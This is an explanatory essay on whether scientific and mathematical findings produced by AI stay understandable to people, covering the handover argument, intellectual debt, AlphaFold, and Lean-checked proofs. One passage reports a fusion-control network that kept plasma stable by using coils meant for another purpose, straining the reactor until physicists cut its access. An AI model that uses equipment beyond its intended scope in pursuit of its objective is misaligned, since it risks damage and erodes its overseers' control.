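# Whether AI-discovered knowledge can remain understandable to humans

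## What it means to understand a discovery, and the argument that people will stop doing so

Scientists and mathematicians now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the structures of molecules, design experiments and prove theorems. They can often check that a result is right well before anyone can explain why. Philosophers, scientists and a few public figures have worried for two decades that people might go on collecting reliable results while losing the ability to follow the science behind them. Whether that will happen depends partly on the AI systems and partly on what counts as understanding.

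In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, the machine-learning researcher Heidari and the philosopher Mohseni (2026) use a thought experiment about an oracle that correctly answers any question. It could provide a vaccine against a new virus, a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture, or the structure of a protein that no one has imaged. The oracle never gives its reasons, and people may be unable to work them out. Heidari and Mohseni think that most people would use the answers and would be right to. But people in a world that relied on the oracle would understand few of the many truths they knew. Nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the work if the oracle stopped answering.

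A patient who hears from a reliable doctor that a vaccine prevents a disease thereby knows that it does, but understanding requires a person's own grasp of the reasons, which testimony can't provide. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. They apply a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. The oracle's users fail this criterion because they must consult it about each new case. Krenn, a physicist, met the criterion while working with an algorithm that draws quantum-optics experiments as graphs. When one of its designs produced entanglement, a quantum link, between particles with two states each,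 Krenn's group saw at once which structure made the design work and extended it to particles with more states. Understanding a claim means being able to explain why it holds, challenge it, and use its ideas on new problems.

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding a discovery into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep exercising the relevant skills without depending wholly on one AI system. For a machine-written proof, comprehension means identifying the key ideas, critical assessment means criticising them, and capability retention means reproducing the argument without the machine and extending its methods. It is possible to have one of these abilities without the others. A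 student who has read a good summary might explain a proof fluently but be unable to spot a false step. A department whose members can explain and challenge proofs today might, twenty years from now, have trained nobody who can do either. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to remain feasible for many AI results, but think over-reliance most readily erodes the other two abilities.

A discovery can be understood without any one person understanding all of it. With an ordinary vaccine, an immunologist can explain the immune response, a statistician can defend the trial, a chemist knows why the formulation is stable, and each can question the others. Heidari and Mohseni count such a group as understanding the vaccine even if no member could give the whole account. They also cite a warning from the philosopher Kenneth Boyd that group understanding becomes an empty phrase if no member has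 to grasp anything. They therefore require that human members understand the parts between them, that the community can check and contest the claim, and that it passes these abilities on to newcomers. The oracle's vaccine fails this test because nobody understands any part of why it works.

A verified finding is a claim whose correctness people have checked by accepted methods, such as a trial, a replication or a formal proof check. An understood finding is a verified finding that some people can also explain, defend and contest. Verification has limits. A formal proof check, for instance, proves only the statement as someone encoded it, and only if the checking software is sound.

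### Opaque models, opaque findings and findings nobody has read

People call AI a "black box", a system whose outputs they can observe but whose reasons they cannot follow. The phrase covers situations that have little in common.

People can sometimes understand an AI's discovery without understanding how the model found it. By July 2026, Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant, the Jacobian, is a nonzero constant. A reader can check a proposed counterexample by computing the determinant and then showing that the map has no inverse, for example because it sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), called this one extremely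 quick to verify. He also thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had located it (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*). Nobody can fully follow the computation inside Fable that led to the counterexample.

In other cases, people cannot follow the finding itself, even when it is written out in full. The standard example is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof, from the 1970s, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They had to show that each of more than a thousand configurations has a property called reducibility, and they used a computer to do it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, notes that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko judged the proof not "surveyable", meaning that mathematicians cannot definitively check it by hand. But people had designed the strategy and could understand the program,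 and Heidari and Mohseni think this is part of why mathematicians came to accept the proof. An AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that any human understood. Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist, has the same worry about scientific theories in *The Industrialization of Research*. Beyond the opacity of models, which Jeannot treats as a known limitation, Jeannot fears theories that predict accurately but rest on intermediate concepts no human chose, so that scientists cannot argue about the theories, extend them or tell where they fail.

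People could understand other findings if they had the time. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model all at once that month. A specialist with a few free weeks may well be able to understand some of them, but it would be hard to find enough such specialists for all 722. Krenn and Champion report that physicists usually need weeks to understand the physical processes behind a computer-designed experiment, as they did with a 2017 design for entangling photons that they eventually worked out.

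These problems have different remedies. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what a trained model represents and computes, might reveal how Fable reached its counterexample, but it would not help people understand the four-colour proof. Clearing a backlog of unread manuscripts mostly requires people to read them.

### The handover argument

The fear that people will stop understanding science rests on a chain of claims. Its proponents stress different links. Put together, the argument has four premises:

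1. AI systems produce a growing share of findings in forms that people do not follow.
2. People use findings that work without waiting for an explanation.
3. People recover explanations more slowly than new findings arrive.
4. Reliance on unexplained findings wears down the skills that people would need to recover the explanations.

Therefore understanding passes from people to AI systems, gradually and without anyone deciding that it should.

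Premise 1 is about findings, not models. Fable's counterexample does not count towards it, because people can read the result. Opaque findings do count, as do findings that nobody has had time to read.

Premise 2 rests on a practical incentive, since a laboratory with a working answer has little reason to wait for an explanation before using it. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) says of mathematics that, for anyone who cares about applications, avoiding AI-enabled discoveries "is not an option". The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the resulting accumulation of unexplained answers intellectual debt.

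On premise 3, Dahlgren's *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* relays a comparison in which generating a proof is like gathering ingredients, verifying it is like cleaning them, and digesting it, which means turning it into ideas other mathematicians can use, is like cooking. Generation used to be the bottleneck, but with AI the bottleneck is digestion. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that if AI output outgrows people's capacity to absorb it, the share of verified findings that anyone understands will fall.

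How far the understood share of findings falls depends on premise 4. Suppose that a field has 1,000 verified findings and researchers understand 900 of them. Each year 100 new findings arrive and researchers explain 60. After ten years they understand 1,500 of 2,000 findings, so the share has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent. It will keep falling towards 60 per cent, the ratio of explanations to new findings, but not below it. The first three premises therefore lead to a growing backlog and a partial loss of understanding. If the number of findings explained each year also shrinks towards zero because fewer people can explain them, the share falls towards zero too.

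Jeannot describes how the number of people able to understand discoveries could shrink. If an AI system does in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, a university may reasonably hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output rises at first, but some years later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually the expertise needed to evaluate and correct the AI systems begins to decline. People might then need AI to explain theories as well as to generate them, a dependency with "no obvious exit".

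The argument needs only a weak reading of its conclusion, on which people stop understanding discoveries, whatever goes on inside the machines. The strong reading adds that AI systems come to hold the understanding people once held, which assumes that such systems are capable of understanding.

The claim that the handover would be dangerous is separate and needs its own premises. One, from Heidari and Mohseni, is that a community needs understanding to foresee failures, find their causes and fix them, and that the systems it depends on can fail. AI that is more accurate than human researchers today may not stay accurate in new domains, and it may not pursue human ends. Someone could accept all four premises of the handover argument and still deny that the handover would be dangerous, perhaps because other safeguards would catch the failures. Someone could also regret the handover without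 thinking it dangerous. Heidari and Mohseni also hold that understanding is valuable in its own right, and that a society that cannot contest what it relies on does not govern itself, even if nothing goes wrong.

### Who has made the case

An early version of this argument appears in a one-page story by Chiang (2000) in the journal *Nature*. The story is an imagined editorial written 25 years after the last report of original human research. Genetically enhanced "metahumans" do the science and share it by direct neural transfer. Ordinary scientists interpret cryptic translations of the results and take apart devices to find the physical principles behind them.

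The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the technical vocabulary for this problem in a 2004 book and sharpened it in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). In the paper, he called a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given moment if the agent does not then know some "epistemically relevant" element of it. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all such elements. Humphreys held that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to reproduce. This puts people in what he called the "anthropocentric predicament" of having to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Beisbart later objected that the definition leaves open which elements are relevant. A scientist can know something about each part of a simulation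 divided into large stages, but if the parts are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposed instead to measure a method's opacity by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Humphreys was writing about simulation, but the mathematician Steven Strogatz turned a similar idea into a prediction about science as a whole. Horgan's column *The End of Insight*, named after Strogatz's 2006 essay, traces that prediction over the following years. In 2006, Strogatz argued that mathematicians were less and less able to explain why their results were true, and he expected the problem to spread to physics and later to biology and the social sciences. By 2018, after the program AlphaZero had taught itself to beat the best chess software, he predicted a short period in which machines would explain their insights to people, followed by a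 long one in which people would be "spectators". He acknowledged that people might not mind, as long as the machines cured their diseases.

Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, brought the worry to a general readership with *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in *The Atlantic* in June 2018. He feared that AI would reach its goals without being able to explain how, and that people who were "merely accepting the results" would lose the capacity for thought. The essay reads more as a set of questions than as an argument, but it does include premise 4, the step from relying on answers to losing an ability.

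Academic work of the past three years has developed other parts of the argument. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do, so a handover could go unnoticed. Evans and Duede (2025), in *After science*, observed that people's ability to control nature is starting to outpace their understanding of it. Several writers took up the subject in 2026 as AI systems began to settle long-open mathematical problems. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, is among the more cautious, suggesting that future systems may produce theories humans cannot comprehend. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs have only ever been what the work leaves behind.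 Heidari and Mohseni come closest to the full argument. They describe an erosion that continues until a community can no longer examine and contest the knowledge it relies on, and they propose a two-part test for which research tasks people should delegate to AI.

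## How prediction comes apart from explanation in the empirical sciences

The handover argument starts from findings that people do not understand. In physics, biology and medicine, many of these findings come from models that researchers trained to make predictions, and the training does not require the models to explain them.

### From data to a prediction

Planetary orbits make a good test case because people already have the explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a neural network to predict the planets' next positions. The network had 109 million parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network used the planets' past positions to give each bin a probability of containing the next position. The training program computed the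 error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct bin. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. For each parameter, the program worked out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then changed the parameter slightly in the direction that lowered it.

The program went through 20 billion units of data in this way 25 times. On solar systems it had not trained on, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Training produced a list of 109 million numbers. No step required a cause or a law, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of the numbers.

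A physical law is a very different thing to fit. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. In modern notation the curve is

*r* = *a*(1 − *e*²) / (1 + *e* cos(*θ* − *ω*)),

where *r* is the planet's distance from the sun and *θ* its direction. Fitting an orbit means finding three constants: *a* gives the size of the ellipse, *e* how elongated it is, and *ω* which way it points. Anyone can see what each constant does. Even so, Kepler's ellipse doesn't explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does. It says that the force between two bodies is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², with a single constant, *G*. Together with Newton's laws of motion it yields the ellipse, and it also covers falling apples, which Kepler's curve never could.

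Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network had learned Newton's law of gravity or could only predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do. They trained it a little further on examples of the true forces and had it predict the remaining forces. Then they ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes the force independent of a planet's distance from the sun. Symbolic regression gave Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it relied on piecemeal rules of thumb, each good enough for the task at hand.

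In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the set-up. Dividing space into bins hides which bins are close together, and the original network had learned only roughly where the bins lay. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given. With a long history it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, but with only the most recent positions it formed internal quantities that matched Newton's forces.

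So a network trained only to predict can end up containing a law. But Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's law depends only on the present state of the system, so they knew what to restrict, and they could recognise the forces by comparing them with the right answer. A biologist with an accurate model of an unexplained process has no known answer to compare it with.

### What AlphaFold predicts and what it leaves out

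A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which governs which other molecules it can interact with. AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, predicts this final shape, or native structure, from the sequence of amino acids. According to Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist*, its developers trained it on more than 150,000 structures determined by experiment. About 200,000 experimental structures existed before AlphaFold's public database, and over 214 million proteins now have a predicted structure, according to *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (Wells, Newaz and colleagues, 2026). A 2025 review, *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, cites the developers' figure of two million users. It adds that AlphaFold3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, with remarkable accuracy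 in most cases, though predictions for RNA have been less accurate.

The term "protein folding" covers two problems, predicting what shape a protein chain ends up in and explaining how it gets there. AlphaFold addresses the first. Users can inspect the predicted structure atom by atom and check it against an experiment, but the output includes no explanation of why the chain takes that shape.

Wells and colleagues tested how well AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes a protein takes as it folds. They chose it over AlphaFold3 because the newer model mainly improves predictions for groups of molecules. A cell builds a protein one amino acid at a time, and the chain often starts folding before it is complete. Experimenters have captured a few of these unfinished shapes, and Wells and colleagues compared them with AlphaFold2's predictions using the TM-score, which measures similarity from 0 to 1. A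 score above 0.5 means the two shapes have the same overall fold. The predictions scored between 0.80 and 0.96 for finished proteins, but between 0.14 and 0.47 for nine of the eleven unfinished shapes, which means AlphaFold2 had the wrong fold. The other two scored just above 0.5. The test covered only four proteins because hardly any other data of this kind exist.

Wells and colleagues also report a larger test of eight prediction methods, including AlphaFold2, on 170 proteins. The test used the shapes that each method passes through while computing a structure as a guess at the folding route, and checked whether the guess could separate proteins that fold in a single step from those that fold in stages. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a random protein of one kind above a random protein of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5. The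 eight methods scored between 0.56 and 0.675, while chain length alone scored 0.739.

AlphaFold was not designed to predict the steps by which a protein folds, and its training data contained little information about them. Folding often takes between microseconds and seconds, and the intermediate shapes are unstable, so nearly all the structures that experimenters have collected are finished ones. A model can predict finished shapes correctly without representing how they form. This omission matters for medicine because many neurodegenerative diseases involve proteins that misfold on the way to their native structure or later lose it.

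AlphaFold's outputs contain some clues about how proteins move, but people had to work out what those clues meant. *AlphaFold prediction of structural ensembles of disordered proteins* (2025) cites a finding that AlphaFold's error estimates correlate with how much the parts of a protein move in physical simulations. AlphaFold also often reports low confidence for tau and TDP-43, two proteins involved in dementia. The review *AI-driven insights into protein misfolding and innate immunity in neurodegenerative diseases* interprets this as a correct sign that long stretches of these proteins have no stable shape.

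### When an accurate prediction is the wrong guide

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows what can go wrong when people rely on accuracy alone. The project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each patient.

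The project also tested a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalled in an abstract for the AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the team took the rule to the doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

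Statisticians call this confounding. Asthma looked protective because the treatment depended on asthma and also affected survival. A hypothetical example shows why testing could not expose the problem. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, that 25 per cent would die if doctors sent them home, and that 11 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records learns the 5 per cent rate for asthmatics. When researchers test it on patients they had set aside, it looks excellent, because those patients had the same care and 5 per cent of the asthmatics among them died too. More records from the same hospitals would give the same result.

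Someone deciding whom to admit needs the probability of death given asthma *and no admission*, but the records contain the probability of death given asthma *and intensive care*. The 25 per cent isn't in the data because hospitals didn't send these patients home, and it would be unethical to do so to find out. If a hospital used the model to decide on admissions, it would stop giving asthma patients the care that had made the prediction true.

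The researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women also got prompt and aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk without anyone knowing. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its users could see the weight on asthma and change it.

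Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. The model adds up separate contributions from each factor and from some pairs of factors, and a doctor can inspect each contribution as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was readable with little or no loss of accuracy here. The asthma effect showed up again, along with apparent benefits from chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause. But a readable model only displays such patterns. Doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to explain why the asthma pattern was there and why nobody should act on it.

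### Intellectual debt

The pneumonia project stopped before anyone used its networks on patients. When people do use something that works without knowing why, they take on what Zittrain calls intellectual debt, which lasts until somebody finds the explanation. Drug companies have long taken on this debt by testing substances until one helps. For almost a century, nobody could explain how aspirin worked. Machine learning extends the practice to any field with enough data.

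Zittrain thinks it is reasonable to take a life-saving drug whose mechanism is unknown, and that a model that invents pizza toppings needs no theory behind it. But people can't foresee how even a single unexplained system will behave in unusual conditions. MIT students changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and a leading Google image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. With a theory of what makes something a cat, people could say which changes should affect the label.

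The debt grows when one unexplained model feeds another. Suppose a hospital had adopted the pneumonia network, and a second model used its risk scores to allocate beds. Suppose an insurer then trained a third model on the hospital's bed records, and this model counted a short stay as a sign of good health. Asthmatic patients, whom the network scored as low risk, would get short stays, and the insurer's model would rate them as healthy. To find out why, an investigator would have to explain all three models. A doctor who would have objected to the asthma rule would not see it in the third model, because asthma is not one of its inputs. The hospital's new records would also reflect the models' decisions, and might be used to train the next version.

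Even simple systems can go wrong in combination. Zittrain recounts how the biologist Michael Eisen found a used textbook on fruit flies on sale at Amazon in 2011 for more than $1.7 million. Two sellers were apparently setting prices by formula. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, to undercut it slightly. The other charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price, presumably because it had no copy and would have to buy one. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 in every round, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Eisen could work this out because each rule was a single multiplication, but nobody could do the same for two large neural networks.

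The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten unexplained drugs form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Knowing how the drugs work lets a pharmacologist rule out most of these interactions without testing them. Zittrain points out that without that knowledge, people tend to discover bad interactions after the drugs reach the market.

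No one can add up the total intellectual debt. A bank with badly patched software owns that software, but intellectual debt can build up between systems that belong to different organisations and have no formal connection. Private companies hold much of the data and many of the models, and they may see no reason to publish them as long as the answers work. The debt doesn't show up in performance either, because a model can score just as well when nobody knows why it is right. Zittrain proposes a kind of public balance sheet that would record where people rely on unexplained answers. Developers of widely used systems would deposit their data and algorithms with academic institutions, so that researchers could see which debts had become precarious.

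The comparison with financial debt fails in one respect, because a borrower knows how much they owe, but nobody can say beforehand how much work an explanation will take or whether anyone will ever find it.

### Explanations that began with a prediction

Researchers sometimes explain a prediction soon after making it, and the prediction itself can prompt them to look for the explanation. The antibiotic abaucin is an example. Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026) review its history in *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*. In work published in 2023, a group under the biologist Jonathan Stokes tested a library of molecules on *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many drugs, and trained a neural network to classify molecules as active or inactive against it. The group then ran the network on more than 6,500 existing drugs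 and drug candidates and found nine promising molecules. After discarding any that resembled known antibiotics or damaged membranes indiscriminately, the researchers arrived at abaucin. It killed *A. baumannii* and did not harm the other species they tested.

The network's prediction did not explain how abaucin works. To find out, the group exposed bacteria to the drug and looked for mutants that survived. The survivors had mutations next to the gene for LolF, a protein that helps carry fatty proteins called lipoproteins from the bacterium's inner membrane to its outer one. The group then measured changes in gene activity in treated bacteria, which confirmed that abaucin disrupts this transport. Without this transport, the bacterium cannot maintain its outer membrane and dies.

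These are ordinary methods of microbiology, and they would have worked just as well on a drug found by luck. Gartrell and colleagues say that nobody yet knows exactly how the LolF system coordinates its work. Their illustration of LolF uses a structure predicted by AlphaFold2, so one model's output helps to picture the target of a drug found with another model. The case for the mechanism rests on the mutants and the gene measurements, so it doesn't depend on the predicted structure.

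Mario Krenn's computer-designed quantum experiments led to a deeper explanation. He describes them first-hand in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In 2014, he wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from standard laboratory parts, calculated what each would do, and kept useful arrangements to reuse in later attempts. He let it use two crystals, each of which can emit a pair of photons linked in any of three ways, which one can picture as both red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs allow 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn thought nine-dimensional entanglement was the limit, but a week later the program had found a design that produced ten-dimensional entanglement.

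Krenn and the physicist Anton Zeilinger took a few days to understand how the program's design worked. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair of photons. In the program's design, the photons were in a superposition of all coming from one crystal and all coming from the other, so their crystal of origin was an additional property to entangle. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar trick in the early 1990s, but nobody had connected it with complex entanglement. Once Krenn's group understood the idea, they could extend it to many other cases by hand.

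The group then noticed that the number of ways to combine photon sources followed the sequence 1, 1, 6, 6240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of networks, where they count the ways to divide the links of a fully connected network into sets that each pair up every node. Physicists can now translate questions about these experiments into graph theory, answer them there and translate the answers back. Several laboratories have confirmed predictions that people made this way.

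This is the strongest evidence that machine output can lead to human understanding, but the case was unusually favourable. Krenn's program calculated with known physics and produced a layout of familiar parts whose behaviour physicists could trace one by one. AlphaFold's parameters have no such familiar parts to trace. The most direct approach with AlphaFold is to combine its predictions with experiments that do bear on mechanism. In *DNA origami–enhanced force spectroscopy and AlphaFold structural analyses reveal the folding landscape* (2025), researchers pulled on single calcium-binding proteins to measure how they fold, and used AlphaFold to fill in the atomic detail that pulling cannot show. Other groups have written programs that build in the physics of folding. Wells and colleagues report that one of these, Pathfinder, gave acceptable folding routes for 11 proteins and failed on six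 others, though its developers judged success by eye.

Particle physicists hope that predictions will point them towards things no theory has described. *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026) describes how their use of machine learning has changed. In the search for the Higgs boson, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider knew from theory what signature to expect, and machine learning helped them pick it out. Without it they would have needed between 15 and 125 per cent more data for the same sensitivity. In the newer searches, an algorithm learns what ordinary collisions look like and flags any that deviate. The ATLAS collaboration, which runs one of the collider's main detectors, reported such a search in 2024 and found no significant deviation. If a later search finds one, physicists will still need to work out whether a new particle or a detector fault produced the odd collisions. The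 theorist David Sutherland told Malone that reproducing a result matters more than interpreting the model behind it. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether an anomaly is real, but meeting it won't explain what the anomaly is.

### Control ahead of understanding

Evans and Duede see the growing gap between control and understanding as a reversal in how science develops. Curiosity used to drive people to understand nature, and control often followed. With AI, people can gain control first, in some areas perhaps without any understanding.

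In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see a similar trend in physics. Early discovery programs searched data for explicit formulas, while the best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make predictions without producing any. The researchers compare these models to Mayan astronomy, which forecast events in the sky from cycles without a theory of gravity. They admit that the trend is rough, and AI systems do still find formulas, including a recent candidate for predicting how dark matter concentrates. They attribute the trend to incentives, because where data are plentiful, large models with little built-in theory often beat models designed around a theory. When a law gives a wrong prediction, physicists can ask which of its assumptions is false, and the answer may lead to a better theory, but when a model with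 no stated assumptions fails, they can only retrain it.

A nuclear fusion experiment offers a small example of control exceeding understanding. Martin Riedmiller's team at DeepMind worked with physicists in Lausanne to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a reactor. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Riedmiller says the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again. The team removed the network's access to those coils and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma.

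The physicists could object because they understood their reactor, even if they had not foreseen the strategy. They were exercising what Heidari and Mohseni call critical assessment.

Evans and Duede also worry about motivation. They suggest that if whole areas of science yield control but little understanding, scientists may lose the curiosity that leads them to new questions, and few of the algorithms that take over have any built-in equivalent. They offer this as a possibility and have not measured it. Krenn's experience was the opposite, since a result that should have been impossible kept a group of physicists busy for years. But Krenn had a firm expectation that the result contradicted, and could analyze the program's answer piece by piece.

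## How proof comes apart from explanation in mathematics

Mathematicians prove theorems rather than test them against data, and a proof has usually also shown why the theorem is true. AI systems now produce proofs that establish a theorem without showing why it is true. Software can determine whether such a proof is correct, so the missing explanation is easier to see in mathematics than in biology or medicine.

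Even a very short proof can fail to explain why its result is true. For example, *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 for every whole number *n*. Whether this holds for a given *n* depends only on the remainder when *n* is divided by 6, so it is enough to check the numbers from 0 to 5. They give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6. Factoring *n*³ − *n* into (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1) shows why. This is a product of three consecutive numbers, so one of them must be a multiple of 3 and at least one must be even. A reader can reuse this reasoning to show that the product of any four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 24.

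In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of steps that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other and use to make progress. They argue that the two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. Mathematicians have often valued those ideas above the theorem. The topologist William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians have no production quota of theorems to meet, and that what counts is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" (quoted in Tao, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, 2026).

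### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's users have collected a large body of checked mathematics in a shared library called Mathlib.

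In Lean, a statement is a type of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The trusted program, known as the kernel, works out the type of the object it receives and compares it with the statement. It needs only a short list of rules for this, such as the rule that a proof of A, together with a proof that A implies B, gives a proof of B. The kernel accepts a proof if and only if every step is present and valid, no matter who wrote it or how they found it, so a proof from an AI system can be as trustworthy as any other. But because the kernel checks only validity, its approval doesn't show what a step is for. It would accept both the check of six remainders and the argument from consecutive numbers.

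In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether all of the code compiles without errors, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Lean has had such a bug, so people now run important proofs through several independently written kernels.

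Software can do most of this work, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib.

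Even compiling a formal proof can be hard. Anthropic used its AI model Claude to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

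### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. For numbers *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The zeta function also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ), for each prime number *p*, which connects it to the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the Riemann hypothesis every other zero has real part ½. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly √*x* × log *x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a bound that follows from the hypothesis limits the estimate's error there to about 1.1 million.

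On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and Lean code, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The code filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge had guided Claude through repeated attempts over months, but he wrote in the note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

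The communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which follows Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound.

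Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations, mostly definitions and lemmas, that the theorems rest on.

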